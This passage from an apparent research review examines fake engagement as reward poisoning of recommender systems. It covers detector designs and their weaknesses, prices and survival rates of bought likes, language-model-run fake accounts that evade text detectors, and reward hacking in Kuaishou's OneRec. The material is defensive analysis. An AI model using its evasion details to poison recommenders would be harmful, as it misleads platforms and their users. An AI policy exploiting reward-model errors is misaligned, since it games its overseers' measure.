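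$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\|\delta_t\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r\big(s_t,\pi(s_t+\delta_t)\big)\Big]$$

For a recommender, this could help against profile pollution. If a malicious web page added one false view to someone's history, a policy trained this way should still recommend much the same videos. But the formula treats the reward *r* as genuine. In the earlier example, fake likes raised a clip's estimated value from 0.50 to 0.90, while the best honest video was worth 0.70. Because the clip's false lead is 0.20, a policy that withstands shifts of up to 0.10 in each estimate will keep choosing it, just as it would keep choosing an honest video with the same lead.

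Some defences address false rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention robust training and detection, and cite Bouhaddi and Adi (2024), which deals with reward poisoning in online deep reinforcement learning. Wu, Wang and colleagues introduce the subject with examples from self-driving cars, manufacturing and healthcare, where disturbed sensor readings are an obvious danger. The recommenders in the experiments on VAT and PamaCF predicted users' choices from past interactions and did not use reinforcement learning. Zhang, Cao and colleagues name recommenders that follow the order of a user's actions as a next step, but these do not necessarily plan ahead either.

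Training against worst-case rewards also requires more care than training against worst-case observations. If the adversary may lower any reward by up to 0.10, the clip's worst-case reward falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the honest video's from 0.70 to 0.60, so the policy still picks the clip. When sessions have equal length, a uniform limit lowers every policy's worst-case total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

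The limit has to depend on how much evidence supports each reward. Suppose the platform assumes that any video could have up to 40 fake likes, each worth a reward of 1. If the clip has 50 records, its worst-case average is 0.50. An honest video with 4,050 records falls only from 0.70 to about 0.697, so the policy now chooses it. The same calculation would also cut the average of a newcomer's popular clip from 0.90 to 0.50, even if all 50 of its records were real.

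## Experiments: detecting fake engagement before training

Fake and genuine likes produce the same reward, so a detector uses the rest of the record, such as which account gave the like, when, and what else that account did. The platform can then act on suspicious records before the recommender learns from them.

### What a detector can use

Some signals describe a single account. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2020) presents GraphRfi, a recommender with a built-in fraudster detector. Its inputs include the number of items an account has rated, the days between its first and last rating, and the entropy of its ratings. Entropy is zero for an account that always gives five stars and 1.61 for one that uses all five ratings equally often.

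*Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) surveys other features. A common one takes the difference between each of an account's ratings and the item's average, then divides it by the number of ratings the item has. A five-star rating for a film that averages two adds 0.3 if the film has ten ratings, but only 0.003 if it has a thousand. This helps find accounts that promote obscure items, but it also gives a high score to an honest fan of an obscure film that most people disliked.

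Other signals appear only when a platform compares accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes 16 accounts that all linked to the same website and posted within five minutes of each other. But similarity can be innocent. Thousands of people may use the same soundtrack simply because it is popular. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) warns that its method probably picks up a good deal of this uncoordinated similarity, because TikTok encourages it.

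The order of an account's actions can also help identify bots. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), people tend to mix liking, browsing and replying, while bots often repeat the same sequence. The paper also argues that benchmarks overstate the accuracy of bot detection because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. Comparing bots with very active genuine users would be a harder test, because those users post as often as bots do.

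### When most flagged accounts are genuine

Suppose a platform has one million accounts, of which 1% are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine accounts. It catches 9,500 fakes, misses 500 and flags 19,800 genuine accounts. Only 32% of the flagged accounts are fake, because genuine accounts outnumber fakes by 99 to 1.

That would be a poor basis for banning people, but it could still clean the training data well. Deleting every flagged account leaves 500 fakes among 970,700 accounts, or 0.05%. If each account supplies one record, the number of false records falls from 10,000 to 500. The method that He and colleagues designed for an unknown amount of corruption keeps its guarantee up to about 1,000 false records per million rounds, so detection could bring the attack within its range. (The 500 remaining fakes could still do a lot of damage if they all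 promoted the same video.)

Test results depend heavily on the share of fakes. With 30% fakes, the same detector would have a precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of the accounts it flagged would be fake. GraphRfi's test data had 30% fraudsters. On Yelp reviews, it had a precision of 98.9% and caught 99.2% of the fraudsters (its recall). If only 1% of accounts were fake and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 68%. On Amazon film and television reviews, the same change would lower its precision from 96.7% to about 41%.

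The labels in those tests are also weak. The Yelp labels come from Yelp's own filter, so the test measures agreement with that filter. For Amazon, the researchers labelled users as fraudsters if less than 30% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as genuine if more than 70% were. GraphRfi's listed inputs include the share of helpful votes, so the detector may have been given the same figure that was used to set the labels.

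### Detectors for reinforcement-learning recommenders

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems*, built a detector for a recommender that learns by reinforcement. The recommender finds products by following paths through a network of users, products and features. The detector reads these paths and estimates the probability that someone has disturbed the recommender's input. It has two parts:

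- An encoder, a small recurrent network called a GRU, reads the steps of a path in order and summarises them.
- A classifier with an attention mechanism gives more weight to the most informative steps and outputs the probability of an attack.

The attacks alter the list of numbers that represents the current state. Three versions use the gradient of the recommender's value estimate and differ in how they limit the change. The *l*₁ version alters only the most sensitive number, while the *l*₂ and *l*∞ versions spread the change over the whole list. JSMA selects which numbers to alter, and Deepfool searches for a small change that leads to a different decision. Wang and colleagues extended the study in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems* with a "counterfactual" attack, which swaps parts of one state for parts of another.

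The researchers used Amazon reviews of beauty products, mobile phones and clothing, and generated the attacks for the first 10,000 users in each set. On the beauty data, the *l*₁ attack cut the share of users with a relevant product in their top ten from 13.99% to 6.60%. Cao and colleagues trained the detector on this attack alone and tested it on the others. (Wang and colleagues name the *l*₁ attack as the training data in one place and the *l*∞ attack in another.)

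| Attack | Beauty: recall / precision | Phones: recall / precision | Clothing: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *l*₁ | 89.0% / 91.9% | 78.1% / 80.1% | 86.6% / 91.1% |
| *l*∞ | 87.1% / 91.8% | 75.2% / 79.5% | 87.9% / 91.2% |
| *l*₂ | 11.9% / 60.5% | 59.3% / 75.4% | 9.9% / 54.1% |
| JSMA | 79.3% / 91.0% | – | – |
| Deepfool | 84.0% / 91.5% | – | – |
| Counterfactual | 89.5% / 90.0% | – | – |

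The detector therefore generalised to most attacks it hadn't seen. It missed most *l*₂ attacks on the beauty data, but these hardly changed the recommendations. Less frequent attacks were harder to find, and recall on the beauty data fell to 40.1% when only 11.8% of the examples were attacks.

The test sets appear to contain equal numbers of normal and disturbed paths. If so, the figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of normal paths in the beauty and clothing data, and 19% in the phone data. If only 1% of paths were disturbed, about one in ten alarms on the beauty data would be correct.

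Both papers study disturbed inputs, which leave the learned policy unchanged, not injected accounts. Fake likes change the policy, so the corrupted recommendations become its normal output. A detector trained on that output would accept them as normal. The survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues classifies Cao and colleagues' method as fraudster detection, but Cao and colleagues used no fake accounts in their experiments.

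### Fake accounts, including those run by language models

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest detection rates from 2025 and 2026. Its detector first selects accounts that closely resemble another account or interact with many unpopular items. A small language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each selected account's history and judges whether a real person could plausibly have chosen them. Li and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning, penalising it more for missing a fake account than for flagging a genuine one.

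With 1% fake users, SemanticShield's average results on three datasets were:

| Dataset | Fakes caught | Genuine users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 100% | 0.07% |
| MIND news | 99.44% | 0.24% |
| Amazon clothing | 99.72% | 0.51% |

The six attacks included PoisonRec, in which the attacker uses reinforcement learning. SemanticShield also caught at least 96.67% of fakes from two attacks that were not in its training data. At these false-alarm rates, about 700 to 5,000 users would be wrongly flagged in the example with a million accounts, instead of 19,800.

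The tests may have been small, however. SemanticShield's detection rates for individual attacks are all 100%, 98.33% or 96.67%, which match 60, 59 and 58 out of 60. If each test had 60 fakes, the true miss rate could be as high as about 5% even with a perfect score.

Fake accounts run by language models are harder to recognise from their text. In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested a detector against Agent4SR, an attack in which a language model invents a persona, then writes reviews and gives ratings to fit it. TH-GNN combines the text with the network of users and items and the time between each user's actions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.825 against these accounts, compared with 0.716 for the best text-only detector.

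Swarup and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 4.5% for TH-GNN and between 6.8% and 12.5% for the other detectors. On a platform with 1% fakes, a false-alarm rate of 6.8% would keep F1 below about 0.23, so the reported scores probably come from tests with a much higher share of fakes. The comparison with SemanticShield is also doubtful, because Swarup and colleagues describe it as analysing users' reviews, whereas Li and colleagues' detector uses item descriptions.

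A like has no text, so a detector of fake likes has to rely more on timing and on which accounts like the same things. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested such coordination signals, though on posts instead of likes. They added invented campaigns, written by a language model, to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels, so they knew exactly which channels were fake.

The experiments measured how often each detector ranked a campaign channel above an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A timing detector scored at least 0.95 when the campaign channels posted almost simultaneously, but between 0.42 and 0.54 when they didn't. Detectors based on identical text or shared links also worked only on campaigns with those features. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even across languages, scored 1.00 on every campaign with four promotional posts per channel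 per day.

Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When there was only one promotional post a day and the text contained no distinctive names, the meaning-based detector still scored 0.94 or 0.87, depending on the writing style. But on average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign, because some ordinary channels resembled each other more closely than the campaign's channels did.

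### Deleting, delaying or down-weighting

A platform can delete suspicious records, hold them back until it knows more, or give them less weight in the reward. Item B from the earlier example has 10 genuine clicks in 200 showings, plus 20 fake clicks. If the detector flags 19 of the fake clicks and four genuine showings without a click, deleting all 23 records lowers the estimated click rate from 13.6% (30/220) to 5.6% (11/197).

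Alternatively, the platform could weight each flagged record by the probability that it is genuine. Across the platform, 68% of flagged accounts are genuine, but a weight of 0.68 still leaves B's estimate at 11.2%. Only four in 23 of B's own flagged records are genuine, and a weight of 4/23 lowers the estimate to 7.1%. Down-weighting therefore protects a heavily attacked item only if the weights reflect the attack on that item.

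GraphRfi weights each user's prediction errors by the estimated probability that the user is genuine. Zhang, Hung and colleagues chose this over deleting suspected fake users because detectors often remove genuine users by mistake. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly compares each user's suspicion score with the average, lowers the weight of users above it and raises the weight of the rest. A genuine user who looks suspicious early in training can therefore regain lost weight, but one who looks unusual throughout keeps losing it.

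None of these detectors was tested with a delay before training. Waiting would give a platform time to notice a burst of activity or suspend an account, but a news article may be out of date by then. Also, if a UCB learner doesn't count the records on hold for an item, the exploration bonus stays large and the learner keeps showing that item.

The effect of detection also depends on what the platform deletes. If it cancels B's 20 fake clicks but keeps the fake showings, B's rate becomes 10/220, or 4.5%, which is below the true 5%. With 200 fakes it would be 2.5%, so buying obvious fake engagement for a rival's video would demote it. For a learner that plans over several steps, deleting one action from the middle of a session can make two states look consecutive when they weren't.

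### How false alarms bias the reward

Deleting genuine users at random would mostly just make the estimates noisier. But detectors flag unusual behaviour, and unusual users often have unusual tastes.

Suppose a video has 1,000 genuine viewers and no fake ones. Of these, 900 are casual viewers who like it 5% of the time, and 100 are enthusiasts who like it 50% of the time, so the overall rate is 9.5%. The detector flags 2% of the casual viewers and 40% of the enthusiasts, because enthusiasts watch for hours and like many similar videos. Deleting the flagged viewers lowers the rate to 7.9%, so a video with a true rate of 8.5% ranks higher.

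The platform could correct this by counting the 60 remaining enthusiasts as 100, provided they like the video as often as the deleted ones did. This fails if liking is what makes an account suspicious. If 50 of the original 100 liked the video and all 40 deleted enthusiasts were among them, only 10 of the remaining 60 liked it, so the rate appears to be 17% instead of 50%.

An overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem. If enthusiasts are 1% of all users, flagging 40% of them adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. Average accuracy can hide it too. On the news data, Li and colleagues report a top-50 hit ratio of 11.51% under attack and 11.50% after SemanticShield removed the accounts it had flagged. These averages don't show whether some groups got worse recommendations.

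Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured false alarms by group. For one of the quiet campaigns, they set the meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the fake channels. It then wrongly flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels overall. The rate was 30% for channels focused on alternative geopolitics, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Channels that repeated the same sources as one another were most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

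### Fakes that nobody has caught

Detectors usually learn from fake users that someone has already caught or simulated. During training, LoRec labels every user in the platform's log as genuine, although some may be fake, and takes its examples of fake users from a separate set. Zhang, Sun and colleagues add a term that discourages extreme predictions, so that the detector doesn't become too confident about these uncertain labels.

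Missing labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose an old filter has caught 6,000 of 10,000 fakes. A new detector catches 95% of those but only 20% of the other 4,000. It catches 6,500 fakes in all, or 65%, but a test that uses the old filter's labels would put its detection rate at 95%. The test would also count the 800 fakes that only the new detector caught as false alarms.

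Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested what happens when a new attack differs from the known examples. They gave GraphRfi and LoRec only simulated bandwagon attacks to learn from. The table shows the percentage of MIND users who had a promoted article in their top 50:

| Attack | No defence | GraphRfi | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.012 |
| DP | 0.099 | 0.123 | 0.004 |

GraphRfi made the unfamiliar DP attack more successful. GraphRfi treats unpredictable users as suspicious, whereas the DP attack uses a recommender's own predictions to build its fake users. LoRec also uses a language model to assess whether a user's history looks fraudulent, which probably explains why it generalised better. However, LoRec's developers ran the comparison, and none of the attacks were designed to evade it.

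Real attackers can see which of their accounts survive and make new ones like them. A detector that catches 95% of today's fakes may therefore catch far fewer of the next batch. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on other kinds of model, where attacks designed to evade detection defeated many detectors.

A detector that attackers can evade may still limit the damage. On Telegram, the campaigns that were hard to find posted a quarter as many promotional messages per channel as the ones that were easy to find. If fake likes follow the same pattern, attackers would need more accounts or more time to have the same effect on the reward.

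## Observations: bought engagement on working platforms

Outsiders can test a platform's defences by buying fake engagement and counting how much remains weeks later, even though they can't see which accounts its detectors have flagged. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research organisation in Riga, has run such tests since 2019.

### What €252 buys

Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe the sixth round in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four each on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X, Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte. They published 126 non-political posts from these accounts and ordered engagement for the posts from ten commercial sellers between September and November 2025.

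| Engagement delivered | Total | Average per post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 37,814 | 300 |
| Views | 27,653 | 219 |
| Comments | 17,553 | 139 |
| Shares | 16,025 | 127 |

The researchers identified 30,011 accounts that took part in the delivery. They put the total cost at €252, or about €2.50 per 1,000 reactions. (Their summary gives the same €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, so the price may be slightly wrong.)

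In the earlier example with hypothetical weights, 234 fake likes or 47 fake shares were enough to raise the average reward of a video with 900 genuine viewings from 0.74 to 1.00. The average post in this experiment received more than either number, for about €2. If a platform counted these reactions as genuine, money would hardly limit an attack on a video with a small audience.

Prices also affect which signal is better to fake. Tubefilter (2026) reports a price survey by Surfshark, which sells privacy software. A thousand shares cost an average of $68 on TikTok and $17 on YouTube, while a thousand likes usually cost $10 to $25 on any platform. At those prices, the 47 shares would cost $3.20 on TikTok and $0.80 on YouTube, and the 234 likes would cost $2.34 to $5.85. Shares would be clearly cheaper than likes on YouTube, but neither would be clearly cheaper on TikTok.

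The reason the prices differ is unclear. Tubefilter suggests that shares may matter less to YouTube's recommendations. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat high prices for fake accounts as a sign that the platform makes them hard to create, and high prices for shares could likewise mean that the platform makes them hard to fake.

Some of the defences discussed earlier, such as counting each account only once per item, help only if accounts are hard to get. The cheapest accounts in the NATO survey, for Instagram, cost about 0.8 euro cents each, and the most expensive, for VKontakte, cost about 72 cents. A rule that forces an attacker to use more accounts would therefore raise the cost far more on VKontakte than on Instagram.

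The sellers also have many other customers. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced four of the researchers' ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers. One seller, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at the same address between September 2023 and October 2025. At the experiment's average price, that would buy very roughly 90 million reactions.

Sellers reuse their accounts, so the accounts that engaged with the test posts had also promoted cryptocurrency schemes, Indian politicians and videos of Chinese missiles. A recommender that learns which items appeal to the same people could wrongly link these customers' posts to one another. IndirectAD creates such links deliberately, but here they would be a side effect of the reuse. A detector could also look for these links.

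### How much was left after four weeks

The researchers tracked the engagement on each post for four weeks and checked the accounts behind it after five weeks. The table includes engagement figures from the previous round, which Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) describe in an earlier report, also titled *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*.

| Platform | Engagement left, 2024 | Engagement left, 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
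|---|---|---|---|
| X | 61.9% | 43.4% | 82% |
| YouTube | 78.7% | 56.2% | 55% |
| TikTok | 99.9% | 68.1% | 4% |
| VKontakte | 99.3% | 70.4% | 96% |
| Facebook | 93.5% | 79.4% | 39% |
| Instagram | 98.6% | 84.0% | 22% |
| Bluesky | – | 100% | 55% |

(For TikTok in 2025, the report's table gives 68.13% but its text gives 83.13%.)

Across the six platforms in both rounds, the average share of bought engagement that remained fell from 89% to 67%, or to 69% with the higher TikTok figure. The average was between 92% and 95% in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 rounds. Platforms seem to have become better at removing bought engagement, but the comparison is rough because the latest round used more posts and more sellers. The 2024 round had 44 posts and cost €58.

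Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk suggest that their 2024 campaign probably escaped notice because it was so small. If so, the results apply more to sellers promoting one video than to a campaign with millions of fake likes. The experiment also covers only ordinary commercial bots. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, contributed a chapter on newer bots that use AI to write comments suited to the conversation they join, and these may survive longer.

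Deleting a bot account does not always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted 55% without removing any engagement. TikTok removed a good part of the engagement but hardly any accounts. For a recommender, removing the engagement matters more, because a deleted bot's like can still raise the reward if it stays in the training data.

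But the count under a post doesn't show what the recommender learned from. A platform may leave a suspicious like on display but exclude it from training, perhaps to avoid telling the seller which accounts it has caught. It may also have trained on a like before deleting it. On average, sellers delivered 76.5% of the order within 72 hours, so a recommender that learns continuously could train on most of the fakes long before the four-week check. A platform can subtract a deleted click from an average, but it can't easily undo the click's effect on a neural network already trained on it.

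Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of that sample. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts that the researchers pointed out to it directly, but not from their other posts.

### What platforms say they remove

TikTok's own figures are far larger. The company reported removing 118.6 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 (Lanka Business Online, *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*), 147.7 million in the fourth (Business Cafe, *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*), and 86.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 (B360 Nepal, *TikTok releases Q1 2026 community guidelines enforcement report*).

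These totals don't include the fakes that TikTok missed. The 42% drop in early 2026 could mean that sellers created fewer accounts, that TikTok blocked more of them at registration, or that it caught a smaller share. TikTok removed 4% of the accounts in the NATO experiment around the time it was removing tens of millions of others each month. Both figures can be right if most of the accounts it catches differ from those in the experiment, or if it catches them before anyone can use them.

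Business Cafe adds that TikTok removed more fake likes and followers in the fourth quarter of 2025 than before. A total for likes is more relevant to a recommender than a total for accounts, but it doesn't show how long the likes stayed up before removal, whether the recommender trained on them, or how many were genuine. Genuine likes matter here because mistakenly deleting enthusiasts' likes also biases the reward.

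Other platforms publish less on this. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions 10.9 million accounts taken down in 2025, but in a passage about scam centres and similar threats. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that Meta reports how many fake accounts it removes from Facebook but not from Instagram, and that X published no update during their experiment.

### A reinforcement-learning recommender in daily use

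Reinforcement learning may be rare in large feeds, but the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou uses it on engagement data. Kuaishou's two main feeds have about 400 million daily users, and *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that handles about a quarter of the requests on those feeds.

OneRec first learns from logs to predict which video a user will watch next, then learns from a reward model. The reward model has a separate part for each kind of reaction, such as likes, long views and comments. A final layer combines their outputs into a single number for each user and video, called the P-Score. Kuaishou's engineers preferred this to adding up predicted reactions with fixed weights, because a trained network can combine them differently for different users. The engineers still decide how much each kind of reaction counts in training.

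For a random 1% of users, OneRec generates 512 videos and gets a P-Score for each. It then compares each score with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the P-Score of video *i*. The formula subtracts the group's average score from $r_i$ and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Training makes videos with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

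Because of this comparison, fake engagement matters only when it separates a video from the others in its group. Suppose a group has only four videos, with P-Scores of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36. Their values of *A* are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If fake engagement raises the first video's score to 0.38, its *A* rises to 1.34, and the other three fall to −1.34, −0.45 and 0.45. The third video now loses ground instead of gaining it, although its own score hasn't changed. But if the fakes raise all four scores equally, perhaps because the videos share a soundtrack, the values of *A* stay the same.

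The engineers tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic. On its own, it performed about as well as the existing system, with 0.01% more time spent in the main app and 0.06% more in the lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. Kuaishou regards 0.1% as statistically significant. When the reward model also selected from OneRec's suggestions before users saw them, the gains rose to 0.54% and 1.24%, so most of the gain came from this final selection. An error in the reward model would then affect recommendations immediately, as well as through the policy it helps to train.

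Some features of OneRec's design might limit fake engagement by accident. Before one of the training stages, OneRec discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time, which would remove sessions in which bots like videos without watching them. OneRec also tended to show too many clips from content farms, which mass-produce copied and re-edited videos, so the engineers multiplied the P-Scores of these clips by a factor below 1 whenever their share of recommendations passed a limit. This cut the clips' exposure by 9.59% without reducing the time users spent. The same correction could reduce the exposure of a video with fake engagement, but only if the platform had already identified the video.

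### Replacing the reward model with direct feedback

Kuaishou's engineers also found signs of reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards by exploiting errors in the reward model. In one test, they rewarded OneRec for the predicted probability that a user would view a recommended video. Letting the model learn from its own latest suggestions raised the predicted probability by 5.61%, but users spent only 0.04% more time in the app.

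*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the next version, which can learn directly from what users do. Its reward depends on watch time, adjusted for the video's length and the viewer's habits. For example, if a viewer has watched 20 videos of about a minute and watches a new one for longer than she watched 17 of them, the new video scores 0.85. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of +1, videos the viewer marked with "dislike" get −1, and the system ignores the rest.

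This reward doesn't include likes, shares or comments, so buying them can't raise it directly. But bots can also watch videos, and views are among the cheapest kinds of engagement to buy. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 would buy 156,000 views on X. It isn't clear how many purchased views would count as long views on Kuaishou.

The rule limits the influence of each record, because even a very long watch earns no more than +1. But it doesn't limit the number of records, and it lets fake watches displace genuine ones. In a batch of 1,000 watches with no dislikes, 250 get a positive reward. If 50 fake watches have the highest scores, only 200 genuine ones can get a positive reward.

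Fake dislikes do much less to suppress an obscure video than fake long watches do to promote it, at least in this part of the training. The engineers wanted to stop negative rewards from destabilising training, so they made a dislike count for less when the model was already unlikely to choose the video. By their formulas, if the model gives a token in the video's code a probability of 0.001, a dislike pushes that token's score down about a thousandth as hard as a long watch pushes it up.

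Kuaishou's engineers argue that direct feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking. That makes sense for errors a reward model would introduce, because the policy has no reward model to exploit. But learning directly from feedback doesn't correct fake watches, which are errors in the feedback itself. Bought comments could mislead the P-Score, and fake watch time could mislead both designs.

The live results don't show a clear advantage for direct feedback either. These are the changes in the main app compared with the first version of OneRec:

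| Source of reward | Time in app | Likes | Comments | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.269% | +6.552% | +15.472% | +12.024% |
| Direct feedback | +0.299% | +2.435% | +0.944% | +0.803% |
| Both | +0.283% | +7.010% | +8.763% | +5.270% |

The first two rows differ in time spent by 0.03 percentage points, well below the 0.1 that Kuaishou counts as significant. The larger differences are in comments and shares, which the reward model includes but the watch-time reward does not. For the main live test, the engineers used only direct feedback and a larger model that could read longer histories. Time spent rose by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in Kuaishou Lite.

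Neither evaluation includes a test with fake feedback. The live tests compare recommenders on ordinary traffic, which may already contain bots, and they measure engagement. If bots spent longer watching what one recommender suggested, that recommender would look slightly better in such a test.

Fake histories could also corrupt the first stage of training in both versions, as they did in the *AlignPoison* tests of a similar system. Similar videos share parts of their codes. This sharing helps new videos but could also spread false signals, as the shared soundtrack did.

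OneRec-V2 gained more when it learned from reactions to its own recommendations as well as to those of the older system. This is the feedback loop from the bandit theory. For now, OneRec is closer to a contextual bandit, and much of the multi-step theory doesn't apply directly, because each reward concerns a single video and OneRec doesn't learn discounted Q-values. Its engineers list direct optimisation of long-term value as future work.

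When OneRec-V2 handled all requests in a test group, views of videos with little history fell by 44.7% in Kuaishou's main app and by 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite, compared with the first version. Fewer genuine views may make new videos even cheaper to promote with fake engagement, and may give honest newcomers a stronger reason to buy engagement to get started.

### From bought engagement to what real people see

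Fake engagement harms other users' recommendations only if it gets past the platform's filters and changes what the recommender learns. The NATO experiments show that a lot of it stays visible, and the OneRec reports show that Kuaishou uses a recommender of the kind exposed to this attack. But Kuaishou wasn't one of the seven platforms tested, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues don't say whether any of the seven uses reinforcement learning to rank posts.

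They also didn't measure how many additional real people saw the posts. All 126 posts were meant to receive purchased engagement, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. The advertising test produced 206,234 views for €130, but platforms show advertisements because somebody has paid for them, so the test doesn't show that fake comments made the advertisements reach more people.

In 2020, a reporter spent about $50 on TikTok followers, likes and views for Vice's *All of My TikTok Followers Are Fake*, and his video game clip rose in the ranking for a hashtag. He points out that the higher rank could have put the clip in front of more real users. He had no similar clip without fake engagement for comparison, so the test doesn't show that the purchase caused the rise. It also doesn't show that a learner was involved, because a page that sorted clips by number of likes would have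 moved his clip up too. On such a page, the clip would have moved back down as soon as TikTok deleted the likes.

Researchers also audit TikTok with accounts they control, having them react to chosen topics and recording how their feeds change. This shows how quickly the recommender adapts to a user's own behaviour. To test for poisoning, where one account's behaviour changes what other people see, researchers would have to look at the feeds of accounts that hadn't reacted to the topic.

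Even a proper comparison of reach wouldn't show whether fake likes had corrupted the recommender's reward, because high like counts can also persuade people to click. Suppose 10% of viewers would click on a video with few likes, but 12% click when they see that it has 10,000. The additional clicks come from real people, so a recommender that learns the 12% rate has correctly predicted how viewers respond to the displayed count. Hiding the count would remove this effect, but removing the fake likes from the training data would not. The reverse would be true if the fake likes had corrupted the reward instead.

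A platform could separate the two effects by adding fake likes to a random selection of videos and dividing those videos into four groups:

| | Recommender trains on the fake likes | Platform excludes them from training |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers see them in the count | Persuasion and poisoning | Persuasion only |
| The count leaves them out | Poisoning only | Neither |

It would then compare how often it showed the videos in each group to real users. It would also have to keep the fake likes out of any count that the recommender uses to rank videos, because they could affect the result that way too.

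Only the platform can control what its recommender trains on. Outsiders could learn from published ranking code how much a like or a share counts, but not which fake engagement the platform had already filtered out. They could still measure the combined effect of filtering and ranking by publishing pairs of similar videos, buying engagement for a randomly chosen video in each pair, and counting the genuine views of both. They would need many pairs, because the reach of new videos varies widely. They would also need the platform's help to tell genuine views from fake ones.

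None of these experiments measures the effect of bought engagement on a recommender known to use reinforcement learning. The evidence that fake engagement can mislead such a recommender still comes from theory, logged data and simulations, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain after a working platform's filters are applied.
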